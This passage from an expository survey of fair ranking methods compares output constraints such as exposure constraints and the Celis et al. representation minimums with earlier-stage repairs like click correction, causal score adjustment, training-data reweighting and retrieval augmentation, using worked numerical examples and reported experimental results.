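They tested the algorithm on 100 films, 20 with Black lead actors and 80 with white lead actors. They used genres as the meanings and IMDb ratings as relevance. The table gives averages over 50,000 random selections of 15 films. Item unfairness is zero when the two groups of films get exposure in proportion to their relevance.

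| What the ranking optimises | Benefit to searchers | Item unfairness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to searchers | 1.518 | 0.186 | 1.016 |
| Benefit under the exposure constraint | 1.509 | 0.000 | 1.010 |
| Diversity | 1.428 | 0.185 | 1.214 |
| All goals, exposure constraint first | 1.489 | 0.000 | 1.045 |

Diversifying over genres reduced searchers' benefit by 6 percent and did not reduce the unfairness between the two groups of films. The exposure constraint removed the unfairness and reduced searchers' benefit by only 0.6 percent, but it did not make the lists more diverse. Wang and Joachims made up the searchers' tastes, so the sizes of these effects mean little outside the experiment. The result also depends on genre being a poor predictor of the lead actor's race. In the academic-search experiments, topics apparently were related to characteristics of the papers' authors,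 and diversity helped reduce unfairness.

### The pool and the scores as inputs

Every re-ranking method here starts from a pool and scores produced by an earlier stage. If the platform had retrieved only workers A and B, Det-Greedy would have no red worker to put in second place, and the linear programme would have no red exposure to equalise. The researchers openly set this problem aside. Singh and Joachims assume that they know each item's true relevance. Wang and Joachims separate the design of a fair ranking from biases in the data and relevance estimates, and study only the design.

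FA\*IR and Det-Greedy also leave scoring errors within a group uncorrected. They can move C above B, but they never move D above C, because both keep each group in order of score. If the model has underrated D more than C, for instance because D had a career break, a rule about red and blue workers still leaves D below C.

Training with a fairness loss changes the scores but depends on the same kinds of inputs as re-ranking. The loss uses relevance labels where re-ranking uses scores, and the web benchmark that Oosterhuis and colleagues used supplies about 125 preselected documents for each query.

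## Whether a constraint on the output makes up for a biased source

Fair-ranking methods take the pool and the scores as given, which critics regard as their main weakness. A mathematical reply is that if the scores underrate every member of a group to the same degree, a simple constraint can restore the order that correct scores would have produced. This is correct, but the same constraint can make a list worse when the bias takes another form.

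### The criticism

Patro and colleagues question the "reducibility" assumption, that a fairness problem on a real platform reduces to ordering a given list. They draw on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which argues that such abstractions can make technical remedies "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided".

Selbst and colleagues name five traps that come from overlooking how a technology is tied to its social setting. Two apply closely to fair ranking. The framing trap is modeling only part of the system that produces an outcome, as a paper does if it starts from a finished candidate pool. The portability trap is using a tool in a new setting where it may not fit. For example, researchers test ranking algorithms on the COMPAS and German credit data, which came from classification tasks, and Patro and colleagues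 warn that such data are often far from the settings where anyone would use a fair ranking.

The criticism is most serious when different causes produce the same list. A model may underrate women, a retriever may miss their CVs, or the profession may have few women. A rule that requires four women in the top ten treats these cases alike, although Fang and colleagues write that each source of bias ideally needs its own intervention and its own measurement. The rule also removes the imbalance that might have led someone to look for the cause. An auditor who checks only the final list will find four women on it, even though the company may still be using the unadjusted scores elsewhere.

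Ferrara's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds a statistical argument and a structural one. The statistical argument is that unequal treatment can produce an outcome that looks fair. A model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the totals while individuals still face different rules. The structural argument concerns rankings built from people's pairwise comparisons of candidates. Evaluators may prefer members of their own group, and popular candidates may be compared more often than others. An algorithm can then rank some candidates below their merit because they were compared less often.

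Ferrara concludes that constraining final outcomes is not enough, and that fairness requires diagnosing and repairing the judgments, the sampling and the way the system combines them. The thesis does not compare statistical and structural approaches on the same problem. It gives reasons to address the sources of bias, but does not estimate how much unfairness a constraint on the list would leave in place.

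### Why research concentrates on the list

A platform controls its list far more directly than it controls the causes of a disparity. For example, a hiring site can reorder its results overnight but cannot change who studied engineering ten years ago. Patro and colleagues say the question of whether a platform should try to offset inequalities that arise elsewhere is largely unanswered.

The available data also make it easier to work on the ranked list than on causes outside it. The 2022 Fair Ranking benchmark, which Samuel and colleagues used, supplies everything a re-ranking method needs, but it has no data on Wikipedia articles that were never written. According to Patro and colleagues, standard datasets also leave out changes to a platform's interface, the behaviour of its providers and the other services that run alongside the ranking.

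Another reason is that researchers have treated debiasing and fairness separately. Fang and colleagues observe that people who study debiasing mostly try to improve retrieval and judge their methods by relevance alone. People who study fairness define and measure disparities between groups, but many of them build a fairness requirement into the ranking without removing any bias. Researchers have therefore learned little from either line of work about how much of a gap between groups would close if a particular bias were removed.

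Most papers on representation constraints treat the scores as accurate, so they count any departure from the score order as a loss of quality caused by the constraint. If the scores are biased, some of those departures may improve the ranking.

### A model of biased selection

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines whether the Rooney Rule can make up for bias in selection. The US National Football League adopted the rule in 2002, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head-coach vacancy. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. Supporters argue that the rule offsets bias, while critics worry that it brings in weaker candidates.

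In the model, a committee picks k finalists from a majority group of n applicants and a minority group of a × n, where a is at most 1. The applicants' true potentials in both groups come from the same power law, in which the chance of a potential of t or more is t^−(1+δ). With δ = 1, one applicant in a hundred has a potential of 10 or more. The committee sees the majority's potentials correctly but divides the minority's by a bias factor β > 1. If all its finalists are from the majority, the rule replaces the lowest-rated of them with the highest-rated minority applicant.

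For two finalists and a large n, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the rule raises the finalists' expected potential exactly when φ > 1, where s = δ/(1+δ), c = a × β^−(1+δ) and

φ = a^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/c)^−s × (1 + s/(1+c))] / [s × (1+c)^(−1−s)]

The top of this fraction reflects the potential of the applicant the rule brings in, and the bottom that of the finalist who drops out. More bias always raises φ. With δ = 1 and groups of equal size, φ passes 1 at a β of about 1.85, so the rule helps only if the committee rates minority applicants' potential at less than 54 percent of its true value. If the minority makes up a quarter of all applicants, β has to be almost 6 for the rule to help.

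These thresholds are high because the list is so short. Even with no bias and groups of equal size, the two best applicants both come from the majority about a quarter of the time, and the rule then removes one of them. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if the rule helps with k finalists, it helps with k + 1.

### How a constraint can restore the true order

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020) extended the model to rankings in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*. Item i has a latent utility w(i), its true value to the searcher. The system observes w(i) for items in one group but only β × w(i) for items in the other, with β now between 0 and 1. A ranking's latent utility is the usual sum of value times attention, w(i) × v(position of i). The system cannot compute this sum, so it maximises the same sum using the observed scores, with the constraint that the first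 k places must include at least L(k) items from the underrated group, for every k.

Their first theorem is that, for any set of true values and any β, the resulting list is as good as the best possible one if each minimum L(k) equals the number of members of the underrated group in the first k places of the true ranking. Where the true ranking has a member of that group, the minimum forces the system to pick one, and it picks the right one because the bias has not changed the order within the group. Where the true ranking has someone from the other group, the minimum is already met, and the system picks that person because they have the highest remaining score.

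Suppose the candidates in the first group are worth 10, 8 and 6 and those in the second 9, 7 and 5, but the system scores the second group at 80 percent of their worth, or 7.2, 5.6 and 4.0. Sorting by score puts the candidates worth 10, 8, 9 and 6 in the top four, for a total of 33. If at least half of every prefix of the ranking, rounded down, must come from the second group, the candidate worth 10 still takes first place, but second place goes to the candidate worth 9. The candidate worth 8 takes third place and the one worth 7 takes fourth. These are the four most valuable candidates, with a total of 34.

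However, the constraint appears harmful when judged by the recorded scores, which total 31.2 for the sorted top four and 30.8 for the constrained top four. A researcher who trusted those scores would report a loss of 0.4, although the list actually gained 1.

The constraint gives the same result whether the system reduces the second group's scores to 50 or 10 percent of their true values or subtracts two points from each. The designer therefore does not need to know the size of the bias, which is an advantage over rescaling the scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the bias from past hiring, but their method assumes equally talented groups, so it would count a real difference in talent as bias.

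### Choosing the minimum without knowing the true values

The first theorem is hard to use in practice because the correct minimums depend on true values that the system lacks. In the example, a minimum of half is right because the two groups alternate in the true order. Suppose instead that the first group were worth 10, 9 and 8 and the second 7, 6 and 5, with the second group again scored at 80 percent. Sorting by score would find the best four, worth 34 in total, while the same constraint would choose 10, 7, 9 and 6, worth 32.

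The second theorem shows that such mismatches matter less in a long list. Suppose all the true values come from the same continuous distribution, of any shape. If the groups have m_a and m_b members, the expected number from the second group in the true top k is

k × m_b / (m_a + m_b)

On average, the true top k contains α × k members of the second group, where α is that group's share of the pool. The chance that the actual number falls short of that average by d or more, for d of at least 2, is at most e^(−2(d² − 1)/k). With groups of equal size, the true top 100 has on average 50 members of the second group, and the chance of 35 or fewer is at most about 1 percent. A designer can therefore set the minimum number from the second group to α × k.

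The third theorem gives the value of the resulting list when the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a list of n places, the constrained list has an expected latent utility of

U(best) × (1 − O(n^(−ε/2) + 1/n))

Here U(best) is the expected utility of the true ranking, and ε depends on how attention falls with rank. For the logarithmic formula, ε is just under 1, so the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

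Suppose a system chooses 100 candidates from two groups of 500, and the order of those chosen doesn't matter. If it scores candidates in the second group at 70 percent of their true value, none of them can score above 0.7, while about 150 people in the first group do. Sorting by score therefore fills all 100 places from the first group, for a total value of about 90. Taking the top 50 from each group gives about 95, almost exactly the best possible total.

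Research on classification has a similar result. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that leave out many members of a disadvantaged group or wrongly label them as unsuitable. Under certain conditions, a classifier trained on these data recovers the best decision rule if it must accept the same share of suitable people from each group. This holds, for example, if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the population and random errors affect fewer than a quarter of the true labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the best classifier is fair and robust.

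A rule that equalises acceptance rates fails in that model. If the data are missing many suitable people from one group, an accurate classifier will accept a smaller share of the group members who remain, so the rule excludes that classifier. A constraint that corrects one kind of bias can therefore exclude an accurate classifier when the bias is of another kind.

### Results on Indian exam scores

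Celis and colleagues tested their constraint on scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective engineering schools. The data cover about 287,000 men and 98,000 women. Men scored 30.8 on average and women scored 21.2, and the highest recorded score was 424.

In the first experiment, the researchers treated the exam scores as true values and simulated a biased employer ranking the students. In each of 5,000 trials per setting, they drew 1,000 students from distributions fitted to the scores, multiplied the women's scores by 1, 0.5 or 0.25, and ranked the top 100. Women made up a half, a third or a quarter of the students. A well-chosen minimum for women brought the list's value close to the best possible, and a wide range of minimums did better than none. Without any bias, the constraint lowered the value only slightly unless the minimum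 was very high. The researchers found similar results with citation counts for scientific authors, where a few people have extremely high values.

These results show that the constraint still works when the two groups' distributions are not identical. They give no evidence on whether real bias resembles the model, because the researchers added the bias themselves. They multiplied all the women's scores by the same number, so the women were always ranked correctly relative to one another. The biases were also severe, and a milder one, such as scoring women at 90 percent of their true value, would leave much less for a constraint to recover.

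The second experiment assumed that the exam was biased. Fewer girls than boys attend primary school in India, and many girls leave to work at home or marry, so a woman may do better after admission than a man with the same score. The researchers raised women's scores until their average matched the men's and treated the results as true values. They then simulated admission to 10,000 places using the original scores. Setting a minimum share of women between 11 and 19.4 percent raised the average true value of the admitted students, and a minimum of 15 percent raised it most.

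Women were about 25 percent of the people who took the exam, so the proportional minimum that the theorem suggests would have been too high here. This is probably because the women's scores were less spread out than the men's, with a standard deviation of 39 against 52. Raising them to the same average still left fewer women at the very top. An error in the assumed distribution can thus cause the recommended minimum to make the result worse instead of better, even though the researchers' model of the bias was correct by design.

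### When the constraint picks the wrong people

The recovery fails if the right candidates are not in the pool. If the retriever had missed the candidate worth 9 in the six-candidate example, the constraint would still require two of the top four to come from the second group, and those places would go to the candidates worth 7 and 5. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which otherwise defends correcting a single stage, acknowledges that no later stage can recover a document the retriever has left out.

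The constraint also fails if the bias affects only some members of the group. Suppose the system scores everyone correctly except the candidate worth 9, whom it marks down to 4.5, perhaps because of a career break. Ranked by score, the second group's candidates are now those worth 7, 5 and 9, so the constraint brings in the candidate worth 5 and leaves out the one who suffered the bias.

| Error in the system | Top four by score | Total value | Top four with the constraint | Total value |
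|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group scored at 80 percent | 10, 8, 9, 6 | 33 | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 34 |
| Same, and the retriever misses the candidate worth 9 | 10, 8, 6, 7 | 31 | 10, 7, 8, 5 | 30 |
| Only the candidate worth 9 marked down, to 4.5 | 10, 8, 7, 6 | 31 | 10, 7, 8, 5 | 30 |

The lists in all three rows satisfy the same rule, but in the last two the constraint makes the list worse for the searcher. Someone who counted group members would judge the three lists equally fair.

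*Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (2023) studies how to choose a set of candidates from several biased rankings. Its method also needs a correct order within each group: it finds the best set only if each group's top candidates by expected observed score are also its top candidates by expected true score.

Overlapping groups can break this condition. Suppose a committee underrates both women and Black candidates, so that Black women face both biases. The committee can meet a minimum for women by choosing white women, and a minimum for Black candidates by choosing Black men. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) prove in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* that separate minimums can recover only part of the lost value. In one family of cases with evenly spread values, even the best separate minimums leave the total at 8/9 of what an unbiased committee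 would achieve. Setting a near-proportional minimum for each combination, including Black women, recovers almost all of the lost value. As with two groups, the designer needs to know only the sizes of the combinations, not the strength of the biases.

Constraints on several attributes can also create unfairness within a group. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) points out that meeting all the constraints may require passing over a higher-scoring member of a group for a lower-scoring one. This can happen mainly in groups with low scores, which is especially troubling if those scores reflect past disadvantage.

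### When scores for one group are less certain

A system can disadvantage a group even if its scores are right on average. Rastogi and Joachims illustrate this in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* with an example of 12,000 applicants for 500 university places. A model has good data on the 10,000 majority applicants. It gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them 0.1. The probabilities are right on average for each of these sets of applicants, and they imply 990 qualified majority applicants and 200 qualified minority applicants.

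If the admissions staff read applications in order of probability, they fill the class after about 556 applications, all from the majority, so none of the 200 qualified minority applicants can be admitted.

Proportional representation in the reading order barely helps. If one in six applications comes from the minority, the staff fill the class after reading about 650. About 109 of these are from minority applicants, of whom about 11 are qualified. The staff find 5 percent of the qualified minority applicants, compared with 49 percent of the qualified majority applicants. The minority gets its share of places in the order, but most go to unqualified applicants because the model's ranking doesn't separate them from the qualified ones.

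Rastogi and Joachims propose a different target, which they call equal-opportunity ranking. For every k, the top k should contain the same fraction of each group's qualified members:

expected qualified from A in the top k / expected qualified in A = expected qualified from B in the top k / expected qualified in B

To approximate this, their algorithm sorts each group by probability and repeatedly takes the next candidate from whichever group would leave the smaller gap between the two fractions. In the admissions example, both fractions reach 42 percent when the class is full, which gives the minority 84 places. The rule divides the burden of the model's uncertainty evenly between the groups, but the staff have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 556.

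The researchers compared several rules in 100 simulations with two groups of about 30 candidates, half of them qualified. The model's predictions were fairly certain for one group and uncertain for the other. The table shows the gap between the two fractions, summed over all positions, and how much better each ranking was than a random order at placing qualified candidates near the top.

| Ranking rule | Total gap between groups | Improvement over a random order |
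|---|---|---|
| Sorted by probability | 15.41 | 12.11 |
| FA\*IR | 13.33 | 11.98 |
| Proportional representation | 11.09 | 10.07 |
| Exposure constraint | 9.23 | 11.59 |
| Random order | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Equal-opportunity ranking | 1.07 | 10.44 |

Equal-opportunity ranking was expected to do well on this measure because it directly minimises it. The more useful finding is that the established fairness rules had larger gaps than a random order. The researchers also trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and proportional representation again left a larger gap between racial groups than equal-opportunity ranking did.

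The method assumes that each group's probabilities are right on average and that the people reviewing the candidates are unbiased. It can tolerate one violation of the first assumption. If the system multiplies all of a group's scores by 0.8, the factor cancels out because it appears in both the top and the bottom of that group's fraction. For the six candidates in the earlier example, the algorithm returns 10, 9, 8, 7. But it keeps the order within each group, so it would not help a candidate whom the system had marked down individually.

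Greater uncertainty can help a group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds that a selector who ignores groups can under-represent the one with the more precise scores. The effect of uncertainty depends on how the scores are made. A calibrated model that knows little about a group's members gives them all middling probabilities, which keeps them away from the top. A raw estimate, such as a mark from one short interview, is more extreme when it is noisier, so the noisier group gets more of the highest scores. A designer therefore has to know which kind of score the system uses before choosing a constraint.

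Equal-opportunity ranking also affects the source itself. Reviewers read more applications from the group that the model predicts least accurately, and their decisions become training data for the next model. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers the similar possibility that a hiring panel's bias shrinks as the panel sees how good the candidates from an underrepresented group are. In both cases, the improvement depends on the panel or the training process learning from the new evidence.

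### When unequal opportunity has produced real differences

The scores may also accurately measure a difference that unfair treatment caused. Suppose the second group's candidates really are worth 7.2, 5.6 and 4.0 today, because they went to worse schools. The six recorded scores and the constrained list are the same as in the recovery example, but the constraint now lowers the list's true value from 31.2 to 30.8. As with the red and blue gig workers, it is impossible to tell the two cases apart using the scores alone.

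Whether a constraint helps the searcher depends largely on what the searcher wants to know. An employer who needs someone to start work tomorrow may care about present skill, in which case the constraint makes the results slightly worse. A university may care about what applicants will achieve after several years of good teaching. If unequal schooling hides part of that potential, the scores are too low for the university's purpose even though they measure present skill correctly, and a constraint can improve the admitted class. The second exam experiment rests on this argument, but the researchers assumed the hidden potential rather than measuring it. Records of how women and men with equal entrance scores later performed could test that assumption.

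An institution can still accept the loss to make up for past exclusion or to avoid passing a disadvantage on to the next generation. The recovery theorems neither support nor weaken these reasons.

In either case, the constraint helps the members of the group who were already closest to success. Among the women who took the Indian exam, it admits those with the highest scores, who are likely to have had better schooling than the rest. Girls who left school early never took the exam, so reordering the results cannot help them. Celis and colleagues call their constraint "only a single step in the process", and note that a biased manager can still refuse to hire anyone from a group, whatever the ranking.

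### What a constraint does for each source

The table assumes that the designer constrains only the final list and leaves the earlier stages alone.

| Source of unfairness | Effect of an output constraint |
|---|---|
| The system lowers all of a group's scores but keeps their order | Can restore the true ranking without an estimate of the bias, if the minimum matches the group's true share of the top places |
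| The system marks down only some members of a group | Gives the group more places, but may give them to the wrong members |
| People in two disadvantaged groups suffer both biases | Recovers part of the lost value with a minimum for each group, and almost all of it with a minimum for each combination |
| A calibrated model knows less about one group | Proportional places reach too few of its qualified members; equal-opportunity ranking evens out the chances but requires more reviewing |
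| The collection or the retriever leaves people out | Cannot add them, and may promote weaker members of the group in their place |
| Unequal opportunity has produced real differences in qualifications | Increases the group's share, usually at some cost in present skill, and leaves the cause in place |
| Searchers are prejudiced | Shows them the group's members but cannot make them choose anyone |

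## Repairs made before the final ranking

A constraint on the ranked list does not correct the stage that caused a disparity. A designer who knows which stage caused it can try to correct it there, before the system produces the final ranking. Methods exist for correcting disparities in clicks, scores, training data, the candidate pool and the collection.

### Correcting clicks for position

The usual correction for position bias is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the searcher examined the item. Suppose searchers see the top item every time and click it 40 times per 100 showings. They see a lower item a fifth of the time and click it 10 times per 100 showings. The raw counts make the top item look four times as good. But each click on the lower item counts five times, so its corrected click rate is 50 percent, against 40 percent for the top item.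 A model trained on the weighted clicks would learn to rank the lower item first.

The result depends on the estimate of how often searchers see the lower item. If they saw it a quarter of the time, its true rate is 40 percent and the two items are equally good. Chance also matters more for low positions. Over 100 showings, the lower item's clicks typically vary by about 3 in either direction, which becomes 15 percentage points after weighting. The top item's rate varies by about 5 points. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the items that the correction is meant to help, and an item that nobody sees has no clicks to weight.

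The method also corrects only for position. If prejudiced employers click less on red workers, the corrected rates will still reflect that prejudice.

*Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* finds that a family of algorithms that learn continuously fails to reduce exposure bias in the long run. It proposes an alternative that accounts for an item's position when learning from each response. On two real-world datasets, the alternative made exposure fairer over time and maintained accuracy.

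### Removing a group's effect on scores

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2020) introduces CIF-Rank, a method that estimates how much group membership contributes to each score and subtracts it. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, which the designer has to supply.

One of their examples is a moving company that ranks job applicants. An arrow runs from gender to weight-lifting ability, and further arrows run from gender, race and lifting ability to the qualification score. In the simulated data, the arrows have these strengths:

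lifting = 1 × male + individual variation

score = 0.8 × lifting + 0.12 × male + 0.08 × white + individual variation

The method computes the score each applicant would have had as a member of one reference group, here Black women. A white man with a lifting ability of 1.00 and no individual variation in his score has a recorded score of 0.80 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 1.00. If the company accepts lifting ability as a legitimate basis for hiring, it keeps his lifting at 1.00 and removes only the direct effects of gender and race, which leaves 0.80. If it also considers the gender difference in lifting unfair, it subtracts the 1.00 that being male added to his lifting as well, and his score falls to 0.

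| Applicant | Lifting | Recorded score | Corrected, lifting legitimate | Corrected, gender's effect on lifting removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Black man | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Black woman | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the same data, the white man ranks first by recorded score, the Black man ranks first if lifting is treated as legitimate, and the Black woman ranks first if it isn't. Yang and colleagues treat lifting as legitimate for this job, but they say that anyone who makes that choice must justify it, because doing so reduces the correction.

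In the simulation, white men were 40 percent of applicants but 62 to 64 percent of those at the top of the original list. When lifting ability was treated as a legitimate basis for ranking, the correction reduced white men's share to just over 40 percent, while Black men were selected at 1.5 times their share of applicants. Race has no effect on lifting ability in these data, so an accurate correction should select Black and white men at about the same rate. The difference suggests that the method overcorrected. The corrected lists lost 3 to 4 percent of their total recorded score, compared with at most 1 percent for a quota on race. Because the recorded scores are biased, this loss is a poor measure of harm to the employer.

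The choice of legitimate paths is harder for the COMPAS data on reoffending. Yang and colleagues ranked 4,162 people from lowest to highest predicted risk, as a court might do to decide whom to release first. Black men were 59 percent of the people but 46 to 49 percent of those near the top. The disputed path runs from race through the number of prior arrests to the risk score. Treating this path as legitimate raised Black people's share and left no white men in the top 500. Treating arrests as a product of discrimination left only Black people in the top 500, although each group's share of longer lists was close to its share of the data. These extreme results probably arise because COMPAS scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Many people tie for the lowest score, and even a small increase in white defendants' scores puts them behind every Black defendant in the tie.

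A company also has to apply the correction to new applicants. The researchers trained a ranking model on moving-company data after removing the effect of gender on lifting. Its average precision, which measures agreement with a reference ranking, was 91 percent when they also corrected the test data but only 27 percent when they didn't. When they treated lifting as legitimate, average precision was 83 percent with corrected test data and 68 percent without.

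The method assumes that the graph is right and that no unmeasured factor affects both lifting and the score. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally can't be tested. Comparing outcomes at equal scores could show whether the direct effect of race is bias or reflects something useful that the graph leaves out.

In the moving-company model, everyone in a group gets the same adjustment, so the method, like a representation constraint, would not help a person whom the system had marked down individually. Unlike a constraint, it also needs an estimate of the size of the bias. But it corrects the scores themselves, which a company may use for more than one list.

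### Reweighting the training data

Many ranking models learn from pairs of items labelled to show which is better. Suppose red workers win 40 of 100 labelled comparisons with blue workers, and the designer believes that the groups are equally good. Giving each red win 1.5 times the weight of a blue win brings both groups to a weighted total of 60.

Sonoda (2021), in *A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking*, describes how to find such weights. The procedure trains a model, measures how far its rankings depart from a chosen fairness rule, and gives more weight to pairs won by the group that ranks too low. It repeats these steps 10 to 50 times. Any model that learns from weighted pairs can use the resulting weights.

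Sonoda proves that training on the weighted pairs is equivalent to training on unbiased labels, though with a somewhat different mix of pairs. The proof assumes that the biased labels differ from the true ones only as much as needed to produce the measured unfairness, so the fairness rule determines what counts as bias. If red workers really suit fewer employers, a rule that both groups should win equally often adds an error to the training data.

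In tests on expert search, student admissions and web search, the method was often the fairest of the five that Sonoda compared, which included Singh and Joachims's exposure constraint. But Sonoda measured fairness by comparing pairs, which suits a method designed for pairs better than one designed for exposure. The student data also have only five queries, so holding out a fifth leaves one for the test.

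When Sonoda overcorrected by doubling the coefficients that determine the weights, accuracy was at its lowest and fairness was also poor, probably because group membership pushed irrelevant items to the top.

### Bringing missing groups into the pool

Jaenich, McDonald and Ounis (2024) argue in *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings* that adding a group's documents to a ranking can raise the group's exposure much more than moving its existing documents up. In a list of 100 results where attention falls as 1/log₂(1 + rank), twenty documents in the bottom twenty places have a total exposure of 3.07, compared with 2.95 for five documents in the top five.

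This argument depends on people reading far down the list. If attention halves at each place, the top five places get 97 percent of it, and twenty documents at the bottom get almost none. Even when attention is this concentrated, a re-ranker can move a group's documents up only if some are in the pool.

Jaenich and colleagues predict each group's exposure before retrieval, based on how prominent the query's words are in that group's documents. Their predictions were up to about 40 percent more accurate than those of the next best method. A system could use them to change its retrieval only when a group is likely to get too little exposure.

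Adaptive retrieval enlarges the pool by adding documents similar to those that a reranker has already scored highly. Jänich's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results*, shows that this can make exposure less fair. A document's closest neighbours usually belong to its own group, so the additions reinforce any imbalance in the first search's results.

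Jänich tested six changes to the process. The best overall takes high-scoring documents from every group at each step and gives priority to the neighbours it found earliest. The table shows results with the ELECTRA reranker on Wikipedia articles. A higher AWRF means exposure is closer to the target.

| Articles grouped by | AWRF, ordinary pipeline | AWRF, adaptive retrieval | AWRF, adaptive with group selection | nDCG, ordinary pipeline | nDCG, adaptive with group selection |
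|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of title | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| Age of article | 0.679 | 0.655 | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.594 |
| Popularity | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.580 | 0.608 |
| Age of topic | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.605 | 0.580 | 0.574 |
| Number of languages | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.729 | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| Continent | 0.508 | 0.487 | 0.488 | 0.580 | 0.583 |
| Location, 2021 data | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.332 | 0.333 |

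Group selection made exposure fairer in five of the seven rows with little or no loss of relevance. It did not help with continents and barely helped with location, the two groupings closest to a social concern. This may be partly due to the target, which is equal exposure for every group, with as much for Antarctica as for Europe. Few queries have enough relevant articles about Antarctica to come close to that target.

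Another repair changes the query. Ordinary query expansion takes useful terms from the top results, adds them to the query and searches again. If the top results come mainly from one group, so do the new terms. Jänich's version instead takes terms from the best documents of each group. This raised AWRF in six of seven groupings, for instance from 0.485 to 0.516 for continents, but lowered it from 0.685 to 0.658 for popularity. Relevance fell little or not at all for most groupings, though nDCG fell from 0.641 to 0.612 for the age of the topic.

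The method can learn terms only from groups that appear in the first results. For a missing group, Jänich also tried having a language model write terms or whole queries, which requires none of the group's documents.

### Making documents easier to retrieve

A system can also add text to the index so that the retriever finds documents it would otherwise miss. Taghavi and colleagues, whose tests of retrieval failures came up earlier, built such a method and called it ARGUS. It works before anyone searches:

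1. A program finds the names of people, places and other entities in each document.
2. A model predicts how often the retriever would find each entity when it should, and flags those below 30 percent.
3. ARGUS looks up each flagged entity in a collection of Wikipedia introductions and takes the two best matches.
4. It adds this text to copies of the document, or has a language model write one new version with short explanations. Both approaches keep the original in the index.

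Taghavi and colleagues tested ARGUS with eight retrievers on three benchmarks of difficult queries. Adding the Wikipedia text raised average nDCG on the three benchmarks by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points out of 100. The language model's versions raised it by 2.4, 2.2 and 1.8 points but made one retriever worse on one benchmark.

The largest gains required a much larger index. With the BGE-M3 retriever, nDCG on the second benchmark rose from 21 to 36. Documents there had 2.4 flagged entities on average, and each entity added two copies of the document, so the index grew to almost six times its original size. With index growth limited to 80 percent, nDCG reached only 27. On part of another benchmark, replacing each document with the language model's version achieved most of the gain from adding copies, with no extra index entries.

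The paper attributes the gains partly to choosing the right entities to explain. For BGE-M3 on three subjects from the first benchmark, nDCG rose from 10.4 to 10.9 with random text added, to 12.6 with every entity explained, and to 13.9 with only the entities the model flagged explained. But across the whole benchmark, the model flagged 95 percent of this retriever's entities, so it left few out.

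Taghavi and colleagues measured relevance but did not report results by social group. ARGUS depends on what the reference collection covers. A small local organisation without a Wikipedia page may get no useful text, while a better-known competitor gets an explanation that makes it easier to find. ARGUS could then improve average retrieval while widening the gap between the two organisations.

### Adding to the collection

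If the material does not exist or the system has no right to use it, someone has to create or acquire it. An image library can commission photographs, a hiring site can advertise to people it has failed to reach, and a web search engine can crawl more sites. Fang and colleagues note that indexing may also favour some languages. A search company can change how it indexes pages itself.

Most of this work is outside the control of the people who build the ranker, because it requires money, permission and willing providers. A CV database with 300 women and 700 men needs 400 more women to reach an even split. The site cannot make them sign up, and if few women work in the profession, there may not be 400 more.

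Ranking can still influence which content gets improved. The TREC Fair Ranking track was designed around Wikipedia editors looking for articles to improve. If a ranked list includes articles on neglected subjects, an editor may expand them, which then makes them easier for everyone to find.

### Choosing between a repair and re-ranking

| Method | Main cost | Data needed | When it takes effect | How failure would show |
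|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click correction | Some worse results while estimating attention | Clicks and the chance that searchers see each position | After enough clicks and retraining | Estimates for low items vary widely |
| Causal score correction | Expert work on the causal graph | Scores, group labels and causes of the scores | Once the effects have been estimated | Groups perform differently at equal corrected scores |
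| Training-data weights | Repeated training | Labelled pairs and their groups | After retraining | The gap remains, or irrelevant items rise |
| Fairer retrieval | More computation per search | Group labels for documents | At the next search | The group's share of the pool does not rise |
| Added index text | Processing and storage | A good reference collection | After reindexing | Relevant items still fail to appear |
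| New material | Money and negotiation | Evidence of what is missing | Often after months or years | The collection's makeup does not change |
| Re-ranking | Sometimes a loss of relevance | A pool, scores and usually group labels | At the next search | The list meets its target, but outcomes do not improve |

Re-ranking usually takes the least time and the fewest resources, but its failures are harder to notice. When an earlier repair fails, the gap it was meant to close usually remains visible. A re-ranking constraint closes the gap in the list even if it selects the wrong people, so its designer has to check what happens afterwards.

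A repair can also benefit searchers by supplying better scores or relevant items that were missing. Fang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hiemstra showing that better results can sometimes be fairer too. The evidence for the repairs above is mixed on this point. None of the experiments followed providers to see whether they gained jobs, sales or readers.

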